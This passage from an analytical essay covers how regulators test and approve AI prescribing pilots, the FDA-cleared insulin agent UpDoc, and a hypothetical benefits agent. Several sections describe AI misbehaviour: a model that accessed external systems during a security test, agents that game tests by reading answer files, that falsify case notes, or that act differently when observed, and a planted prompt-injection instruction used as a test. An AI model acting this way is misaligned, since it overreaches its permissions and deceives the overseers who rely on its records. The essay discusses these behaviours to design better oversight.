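The 3 ÷ *n* rule also assumes that later cases resemble the ones that doctors reviewed. In an invented example, an AI makes errors in 0.1% of simple cases and 10% of complicated ones. The first 500 patients are all simple cases, perhaps because the service first attracts younger people who take one drug. There is a 61% chance that reviewers find no errors, and if they find none, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.6%. If a tenth of later patients are complicated cases, the overall error rate rises to about 1.1%, nearly double that bound.

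Doctronic's quotas carry this risk because they count requests across the whole drug list. A drug that accounts for one renewal in 200 has a 29% chance of not appearing among 250 requests. After 1,250 requests, doctors would have seen about six renewals of it, and finding no errors in those six would still be compatible with an error rate of 39%.

The state could set a separate quota for each class of drug. Doctronic's list sorts drugs into about nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and blood thinners. Requiring 300 error-free reviews in each class would lower the upper bound on the error rate to 1% per class, but would take about 2,700 reviews in total. If that is too many, doctors could keep approving blood thinner renewals in advance while the AI renews vitamin supplements on its own.

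Doctronic's AI sensibly passes difficult cases to a doctor, so a good record covers only the cases it kept. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs and GLP-1s, the class that includes the newer weight-loss injections, once the system has proved safe. Results for pills would not show that the AI can renew injections safely.

### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, and Fierce Healthcare reports the main figures. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. Doctors immediately agreed with about 66 of those and asked for more information on the other six or so. Of the 28 requests the AI did not recommend renewing, doctors thought it was right about 19 and too cautious about nine.

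A second doctor then reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the approval rate from 91% but not lower it. In 97% of cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one doctor found it appropriate. The evidence was also limited because the doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small.

Doctronic's contract lists "benchmarks" such as the agreement rate, but doesn't set a number that the company must reach. In Legion's pilot, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have missed both thresholds, as would a rate of 97%.

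The state needs to define disagreement as carefully as it sets the pass mark, because a stricter mark is not necessarily better. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If two doctors agree on only about 91% of renewals, a human doctor would also fail a 98% test. Legion's cases may be simpler, or its reviewers may count only serious disagreements.

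Legion's pass marks also leave some uncertainty. Up to four disagreements are allowed in the first 250 requests, and an AI that doctors disagree with 3% of the time has about a one in eight chance of passing. That AI would almost certainly fail the second test, but patients would already have received those prescriptions.

Agreement can also be high when the AI and the reviewing doctors miss the same problem. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall or an abnormal blood test, the doctor may not know to ask either. The American College of Physicians wrote to the state's medical board in June 2026 that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It added that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. A better test would have a doctor with access to medical records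 separately interview a random sample of patients, and would compare the doctor's decisions with the AI's.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had gone live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill needs clinical judgement, because without it a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

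The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer about the risk at the time, but the board's worry applied more to the later phases. The state promised that in those phases doctors would review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and later check random samples. It also said that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before leaving phase one, but did not define that standard.

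Phasing gave the state time to fix problems before any patient depended on the AI alone. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. By the time of the slides, officials had tightened the requirements on records, removed one drug from the list, clarified liability in the terms and conditions, and started an independent check of Doctronic's data. They had also set up a working group with the board.

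An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. It also reported that the state had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most measurements of benefit were scheduled for later phases. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began.

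Sources disagree about how many decisions will be reviewed in phase two. Under the contract, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the same plan. But Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases. If each of the 1,000 patients made one request, that would mean 100 reviews, and the lowest possible upper bound on the error rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

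### Changes that reset the evidence

Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some of its refusals too cautious. That could help patients who now wait for a doctor. But the newly approved cases would be the doubtful ones that the old version refused, so doctors' agreement with the old version's approvals would be little evidence that the new approvals were right.

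The contract describes feeding clinical outcomes back into training, so the AI is expected to change. The contract also requires a separate testing environment and checks on the software's integrity, which might catch a badly installed update like Knight Capital's. It does not require Doctronic to restart the count of reviewed patients after an update. An earlier version could therefore assess 200 of the first 250 patients, and the version that goes on to work alone could assess only 50. If those 50 cases contained no errors, the upper bound on the new version's error rate would be 6%.

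### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a procedure for later changes to medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and a test for each one, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. If a listed change passes its test, the maker can then release it without asking the FDA again. Congress added these plans to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, as section 515C.

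The FDA's guidance of August 2025, which is not binding, recommends that a plan for AI software contain:

- a description of each change, specific enough to test, including whether it will apply to all users or only to some sites;
- a protocol covering the data, any retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users;
- an assessment of the risks and benefits of each change, and of all the changes together.

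The maker leaves out any change that fails its test. It generally needs a new submission for a significant change that the plan does not list, for a new intended use, or for a change to the plan itself. The law also requires later makers who use the product as a predicate to compare their own products with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not the updated one. This prevents unexamined changes from becoming the basis for later clearances.

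For example, a plan for the 2022 update to the retinal software IDx-DR could have listed the new image-quality component in advance, along with the test on stored images that the maker ran. Sensitivity fell by one percentage point if missing results count as errors, so the update would have passed if the plan allowed a two-point fall, but not if it allowed only half a point.

A plan also has to specify which version each update will be compared with. If every update may be one point worse than the last, five updates could make the system five points worse even though each one passes. Comparing each update with the originally cleared version prevents this. The maker should also add new test cases from time to time, because repeated adjustments can fit the system to the old ones.

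### When a supplier changes the model

These plans assume that the maker controls its software. But a maker may build its product on a general AI model rented from another company. The supplier can change that model or withdraw an old version on its own schedule, for reasons unrelated to medicine. The maker can't describe such a change in advance and may not be able to find out what the supplier altered.

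The maker can ask for a fixed version and a notice period in its contract. This delays the problem, since the supplier will eventually retire that version. The maker then has to treat the replacement as a new component and rerun its tests before switching. A plan could perhaps allow "a newer version of the same model" if it passes the tests, but the tests would predate the new model, which might pass them all and still fail in a way that the old one never did.

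Stored conversations are a limited test for an AI that interviews patients. The maker can check the new model's decision on an old conversation, but in real use the model would ask its own questions. It might leave out the question that revealed a drug interaction in the old conversation. Simulated patients can test the questioning, though a few hundred real cases with a doctor approving each decision would be stronger evidence.

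### When to pause or return to full review

Utah's contract with Doctronic sets clear rules for passing a single case to a doctor, for example when information conflicts or a patient asks. It has no comparable rule for the whole pilot, so no number of errors automatically pauses the AI or returns it to an earlier phase. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and it must end the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

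Legion's AI must reach set pass marks before it can move to the next phase. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* also lists events that send a patient to a clinician, including signs of suicidality or mania. The state's summary of the pilot doesn't give an agreement rate at which Legion would have to go back a phase. European trading rules are stricter on this point because they require an automatic switch-off.

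Officials can reasonably want discretion, because no set of written rules will anticipate every problem. Utah removed a drug from Doctronic's list without needing a formula. But when the medical board asked for a suspension, neither side could point to an agreed level of harm or disagreement that would justify one. Discretion also takes staff time, and the state's slides mention about 40 proposals for new pilots. Officials could set a few written triggers and still be free to act before any of them was met.

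| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious injury that the AI may have caused | Pause until someone outside the company has examined the case |
| Too many disagreements in a sample | A doctor approves every decision again |
| A new model, or a change in what the AI may approve | Restart the count of reviewed cases |
| A new drug or group of patients | Full review for that drug or group |
| Reviewers fall behind | No unreviewed prescriptions until they catch up |

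The state can calculate a reasonable limit for the second trigger. Suppose doctors review 50 prescriptions a week and normally disagree with 1%. A rule that returns the AI to full review after three disagreements in one week would cause a false alarm about once every 72 weeks. If the disagreement rate rose to 5%, the rule would trigger a full review in about two weeks on average. Requiring four disagreements would nearly eliminate false alarms, but detecting the same increase would take about four weeks.

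A running count of disagreements can also shorten the phase in which doctors review decisions afterwards. Legion fails its second test as soon as doctors disagree with a tenth decision, even if it has handled fewer than 1,000 requests. If they disagree with 3% of decisions, the tenth disagreement would come after about 330 requests, and stopping there would spare the other 670 patients.

Patients still need a way to get their drugs while the AI is paused. Doctronic told the state that it had more than 100 doctors in Utah, so it could send them every request during a pause. Before the AI starts working alone, the company should find out how many renewals those doctors could handle in a day.

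## Judging the evidence for an AI agent

Utah's waivers let companies try out AI prescribing, but the state does not call the waivers approvals. The FDA has gone further and cleared UpDoc, a phone app that its maker describes as an AI agent. The app, from a Californian company also called UpDoc, talks with adults who have type 2 diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take.

### The UpDoc clearance

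A clinician enters a treatment plan that includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, a target range for blood sugar and a rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. One part of the software applies the clinician's rule to these reports. Another part, called the UpDoc Agent, converses with the patient and passes on the new instruction. By default, a single adjustment cannot exceed 20%. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

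The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December through the 510(k) route, as substantially equivalent to an older dose calculator called d-Nav. d-Nav also adjusts insulin under a clinician's plan, but patients type in their data. UpDoc's summary, published with the clearance letter, states that "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency relied on software documentation and on human-factors studies, which tested whether patients and clinicians could perform the critical tasks safely. It did not publish the number of participants or their error rates.

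Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that dose calculators fall under an old regulation for software that calculates lung function, and that this regulation has no detailed list of special controls. UpDoc therefore faced no controls like those that required AEYE Health to test its retinal software on new patients.

In June, UpDoc (2026) announced that its product was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". The company also described a platform that helps with laboratory orders and coordinates with care teams. The clearance covers only insulin management, under a plan written by a clinician. It does not let the software diagnose anyone or choose a treatment, and neither the FDA nor UpDoc mentions language models in the clearance documents.

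A government spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, meaning AI that composes text or other content. The two statements may be compatible. In a 2024 paper, the FDA used the term "generative AI-enabled" only for devices in which generative AI is integral, so it may not count a device whose language model only handles the conversation. The law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, describes UpDoc as such a device, with a fixed algorithm setting the doses.

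The FDA also approved a plan for later changes, on condition that the dosing logic stays "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. This prevents a language model from inventing a dose, but not from passing on the wrong facts. Suppose the target range is 80 to 130, and a patient reports a reading of 80 but the app records 180. The calculator will apply the clinician's rule to 180 and may raise the dose unnecessarily. The 20% limit makes one such mistake less dangerous, but three increases of 20% in a row would raise the dose by 73%, unless it reached the clinician's maximum first. The app also cannot lock in response to a symptom that it fails to record.

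UpDoc could measure this risk by running the software on a few thousand recorded conversations, with different accents and background noise, and counting wrong or missing entries. It may have done so during software testing, but the clearance documents contain no such result. The change plan lets UpDoc add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and adding one would be a good reason to repeat the test. Neither published list of permitted changes includes a new language model, so UpDoc would have to judge whether replacing the model needs another submission.

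Some clinical evidence supports the general idea. UpDoc's founders led a randomised trial of a voice assistant for insulin at Stanford, but the FDA did not cite it. The trial ended in December 2022, which according to Innolitics was more than a year before the company spoke publicly about using language models.

Comparing UpDoc with d-Nav, a dose calculator, was reasonable for judging the arithmetic, since both apply a clinician's rule. It was much less informative about UpDoc's conversation, because d-Nav was not conversational.

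### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. On the paper's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says the paper is not guidance and does not set expectations about evidence. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

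The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid according to how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: providing information without directing an action, providing information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

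A chatbot can move from general information to an instruction within a single conversation, so the FDA is considering assessing such devices over realistic exchanges. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The agency would also count needless referrals as errors, so a chatbot could not score well on safety by sending everyone to hospital.

According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the grid, even when the software only gives information. The FDA cleared UpDoc without a clinical study, although it gives instructions about insulin. The clinician's plan and the dose limits reduce its risk, but the FDA has not explained how much evidence such limits can replace. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled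 Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not describe the scrutiny it would expect in each region of the grid.

The maker would then test the finished device, not just the language model inside it, by running it through a large set of prepared cases. This stage, called benchmarking, is like the exams a doctor passes before practising under supervision. The FDA proposes ten elements, and a maker would use those relevant to its product. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the approved task when a user tries to manipulate the device, indicating uncertainty, and performing equally well across dialects. An agent would also have to detect when a tool has failed and stop for a human before doing anything irreversible.

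After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods in rising order of rigour. Each leaves something untested.

| Method | What the maker does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Runs the device on stored information from real patients | Questions the device would have asked |
| Shadow deployment | Runs it during live care but hides the output | How staff and patients would respond |
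| Standardised patients | Has trained actors talk to it | Behaviour the actors do not imitate |
| Clinician adjudication | Has clinicians judge how it handled real cases | Problems that the clinicians also overlook |
| Prospective study | Tests it on new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, and faults in later versions |

When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel or with a median clinician. A median clinician with five minutes and no records would be much easier to match than one with half an hour and a full history, so the FDA would need to specify how much time and what records the clinician has.

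A maker normally derives its pass marks from a specification of what the product should do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how to write that specification for a device that can receive almost any question and give many acceptable answers.

### Whether monitoring can replace proof before sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

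Innolitics, which is paid to help companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers later versions and people whom the study left out, and it can detect rarer harms. If a device seriously harms one user in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a study of 1,000 people would include no cases, while about ten would be expected among 100,000 users.

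Those ten people are also the best argument against the trade, since monitoring can only detect harm that has already happened. Someone also has to do the monitoring. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf has said that the agency cannot oversee AI on its own after release, according to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that this is "not always happening".

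The FDA also may not be able to enforce monitoring after sale. Lenz notes that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, and AdvaMed, an industry group, has already opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new monitoring rules, according to MedTech Dive. If makers win lighter testing before sale and also defeat compulsory monitoring, patients will have less protection than they do now.

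The FDA has allowed itself similar flexibility before. Its guidance on new types of device lets it settle some doubts about effectiveness with data collected after a device goes on sale, but Lenz writes that in practice the agency has been reluctant to do so. It is now going further in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts some digital health companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

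The trade is easier to defend for insulin than for eye disease. Someone taking insulin measures their blood sugar regularly, so a bad instruction can show up within days, whereas missed retinal damage may stay hidden until the next screening. Even for insulin, the FDA would need a way to stop sales if the data never arrived. Researchers who audited 950 AI devices have suggested making clearance lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data.

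### The developer's own approval

The developer of a new language model has to decide whether to release it before an agency or a medical company can build an agent on it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Under the same framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A developer can present its evidence for such a decision as a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can be better than a list of completed tests because the developer has to explain why the tests support the conclusion. Critics can then challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that a model behaves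 the same way in use as it did in testing.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was tightening its safety rules because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a security test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

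These gates resemble self-certification by trading firms, because the company that wants to release the product also judges the evidence. OpenAI has supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, which could give outsiders a role.

Even an excellent safety case from a developer would cover only part of what a buyer needs to know. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns catastrophic and systemic risks. A benefits agency also needs to know whether the AI agent can read a payslip and apply the right section of the law, which only a test on that agency's benefit claims can establish.

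### Why agents are harder to test

A conventional retinal program receives a photograph and gives one of a few results. An agent may receive a letter, a blurred scan or an angry message, and then choose what to look up and what to ask. Testers cannot try every input an agent might receive, so they have to test a sample and hope it includes the kinds that cause trouble.

An agent also carries out a chain of steps, so small error rates accumulate. If every step must succeed and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing a task correctly is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

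| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail nearly one in five tasks that have 20 steps. Real agents can do better because they sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. If the agent repairs four out of five errors, its success rate over 20 steps rises from 82% to 96%. But later steps can't detect some mistakes, such as a misread date that looks plausible. An approver should test whole tasks, since tests of single steps don't measure how often the agent recovers.

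The model inside the agent may also change after approval. Restarting the count of reviewed cases, as Utah could require, is practical if updates come once a year but much harder if they come every month.

General benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing an agent on the job it will do. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper lists three problems with public benchmarks. The questions may have been in a model's training data, the test may have become too easy to distinguish good models, and its cases may not represent the people who will use the device. An agency that relied on a benchmark score could therefore choose an agent that does badly on the agency's own claims.

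An agent could also get a good score by cheating, for example by finding the expected answers in the test files. Anyone who tests an agent on past claims should therefore keep the old decisions where the agent cannot read them.

Cheating matters especially in administration because officials rely on records. If an agent writes "employer contacted" without contacting the employer, a reviewer who reads only the file will think the decision has better support than it does. An agent might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Approvers can reduce both problems by mixing test cases into ordinary work and comparing the agent's account with independent computer logs.

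### What past approvals predict

Past approvals suggest how institutions will treat agents over the next few years. The following forecasts run to the end of 2028.

| Forecast | Cases behind it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators will approve most agents for narrow tasks, often because they resemble an older product | UpDoc and d-Nav; the 877 of 903 AI devices that came through 510(k); Utah's drug lists | Most agents authorised by the FDA come through De Novo or premarket approval, or regulators routinely approve agents for open-ended decisions |
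| Approvers will accept human review as a safeguard without measuring it | DHS's AI inventory; DWP's fraud model; COMPAS in Wisconsin | Most approvals that rely on a reviewer include a published rate of errors caught |
| Fewer than one in ten approved agents will have a published trial showing that people fare better | Trials of patient outcomes linked to only three of 1,357 AI devices; courts that adopted the PSA before its trial ended | At least one in ten do |
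| A serious public failure will lead to stricter rules within two years | Robodebt; the UK visa tool; OpenAI's rewritten rules | The responsible institution adds no binding requirement in that time |

The forecast about narrow approvals is the safest. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA again used the 510(k) route, this time for an app that adjusts insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Companies also have good reason to imitate a product that has already been cleared. Covington says the FDA's earlier AI policy developed by precedent, with the first change control plans appearing in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. But the law firm Hooper Lundy cautions that UpDoc's clearance does not set a required route for other health products built on language models.

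In September 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US health research agency, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. That system may be harder to judge, because if it makes decisions that clinicians now make, a dose calculator will no longer be a close comparison.

Human review and outcome trials could become more common if regulators asked for them. The FDA already requires makers of melanoma devices to show that physicians are more accurate with the device than without it, and it could set a similar requirement for agents. The forecasts assume that the FDA will do this only occasionally.

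The forecast of stricter rules is the least certain, because institutions often relax rules later or never finish them. The CFTC proposed detailed trading rules three years after Knight Capital's losses and then withdrew them. The Home Office stopped using nationality in its visa screening in 2020 and brought it back the following year. Institutions may therefore respond immediately to an agent's failure without making lasting changes.

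### The bias towards famous failures

These forecasts rest partly on a biased sample. Robodebt and Knight Capital are well documented because they failed badly enough to be investigated. An agency that introduced a reliable benefits calculator probably never had to disclose its internal records to a royal commission.

Studying only the systems that failed can mislead. Suppose agencies introduce 1,000 systems, 900 without a proper test and 100 with one, and 5% of each group fail badly. That makes 45 failures among the untested systems and five among the tested ones. Someone who studied only those 50 failures would find that 90% had lacked a proper test and might conclude that testing prevents failure, even though both groups failed at the same rate.

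To learn whether testing helps, researchers have to compare systems that failed with systems that worked. The study of recalls among 903 medical devices did this, but its estimate of the link between missing clinical evidence and recalls was too uncertain to settle the question. The case for testing Robodebt on old files doesn't depend on such a comparison, because the formula was wrong and checking its results against payslips would have exposed the error.

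Counting scandals can also make failures look rarer than they are. Some failures never become famous because the people affected do not know that software was involved. Amsterdam's first fraud model looked about equally accurate for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants until someone compared the false positives. Because a count of scandals may be too high or too low, it cannot show how often automated systems fail.

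Selection bias affects some of these forecasts more than others. The forecasts about narrow approvals and outcome trials rely mainly on counts of all listed devices, including successful ones, though only in US medicine. The forecast about human review relies on both scandals and ordinary approvals. The forecast about stricter rules is the most exposed to bias, because people remember a failure more easily if it led to reform.

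None of the forecasts predicts how accurate agents will be. Most of the systems they are based on were much simpler than current AI, and an agent could be far better than Robodebt's formula at detecting that someone lost a job halfway through the year. The record of those systems is more useful for predicting what approvers will neglect to check.

### Reviewing an imaginary benefits agent

In an invented example, an agency wants an AI agent to decide 100,000 benefit claims a month. The agent reads the form and the payslips, asks the claimant for anything missing, looks up the employer's records, calculates weekly income, and pays or refuses the claim. The vendor submits a high benchmark score, the model developer's safety case, and a test on 2,000 old claims in which the agent's decisions matched the staff's 98% of the time. The vendor also promises that a team of ten caseworkers will review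 every refusal.

The reviewer first asks the agency's lawyers whether software may refuse a claim, and shows them the income formula and what the agent does when a claimant doesn't reply. The lawyers say the software may refuse a claim based on evidence but may not treat silence as proof of income, so the vendor has to change the agent before the review can continue.

The reviewer then sets acceptance thresholds. The agent must refuse no more eligible people than staff do, both overall and in groups chosen in advance. The 98% agreement rate cannot show this, because staff also make mistakes. Independent experts therefore decide the 2,000 old claims again without seeing the earlier decisions.

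| | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused, of 1,400 eligible claimants | 21 (1.5%) | 35 (2.5%) |
| Wrongly paid, of 600 ineligible claimants | 12 (2%) | 12 (2%) |
| Wrongful refusals in 100,000 claims | 1,050 | 1,750 |
| Wrongful payments in 100,000 claims | 600 | 600 |

The agent made 33 mistakes and the staff made 47. On 20 claims both were wrong, and the vendor's test had counted all of those as successes. Because the sample is small, the agent's true number of wrongful refusals could be from about 700 to 1,600 a month. Still, the best estimate is that it would wrongly refuse 700 fewer people a month than staff do. That is a strong reason to continue, since rejecting the agent would also leave people with wrong decisions.

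The result is worse for people with irregular earnings. Among 100 eligible claimants in this group, the agent wrongly refused nine and staff wrongly refused four. The difference could be due to chance, so the reviewer asks for another 500 such claims, which would give about a 90% chance of confirming a gap that large. Staff continue to decide these cases until the results arrive.

Next, the reviewer checks whether the agent does the work it records. Testers compare 500 of the agent's case notes with computer logs of the files it opened and the people it contacted. They also put a decisive fact on the last page of some documents and hide an instruction to approve the claim in others. Even if all 500 notes are accurate, the 3 ÷ *n* rule means that up to 0.6% of all notes could be false, or 600 a month.

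The promised human review would allow less than three minutes per refusal. The agent would refuse about 30,450 claims a month, counting both correct and wrongful refusals, and the vendor's savings estimate included only ten caseworkers, who each have 140 working hours a month. When the reviewer plants 100 wrongful refusals in their workload, the caseworkers catch 30 at that pace. They catch 60 with ten minutes per case, but the agency would then need about 36 caseworkers.

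The agent then processes live claims for a month while staff make the decisions without seeing its answers. This shows how it handles current forms and poor scans, but not how claimants respond to its questions. To test that, the agency can run a pilot that sends 5,000 randomly chosen claims a month to the agent and leaves the rest with staff. Because the claims are assigned at random, the agency can later compare successful appeals and rent arrears between the two groups, which gives it an outcome trial at little extra cost.

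The reviewer approves the pilot with conditions. The agent may pay a claim by itself, but a caseworker who has at least ten minutes for the case makes the final decision on any refusal. A new model has to repeat the tests on old claims and case notes before it handles live claims. If the agent wrongly refuses more people than staff do, it goes back to processing claims without deciding them.

If the pilot goes well, the agency may later want the agent to refuse claims by itself at full volume. The main danger would then be an update that makes the agent slightly worse without anyone noticing. Suppose an update causes it to refuse another 1% of eligible people, or 700 a month. The agency could have experts check 300 random refusals a week and restore human decisions whenever they find at least 18 mistakes. At the agent's normal error rate, these checks would cause a false alarm about once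 a year. After the bad update, they would detect the problem in about two and a half weeks on average, by which time the agent would have wrongly refused about 400 extra people. If the agency instead waited three months for appeals to reveal the problem, the agent would have wrongly refused about 2,100 extra people.
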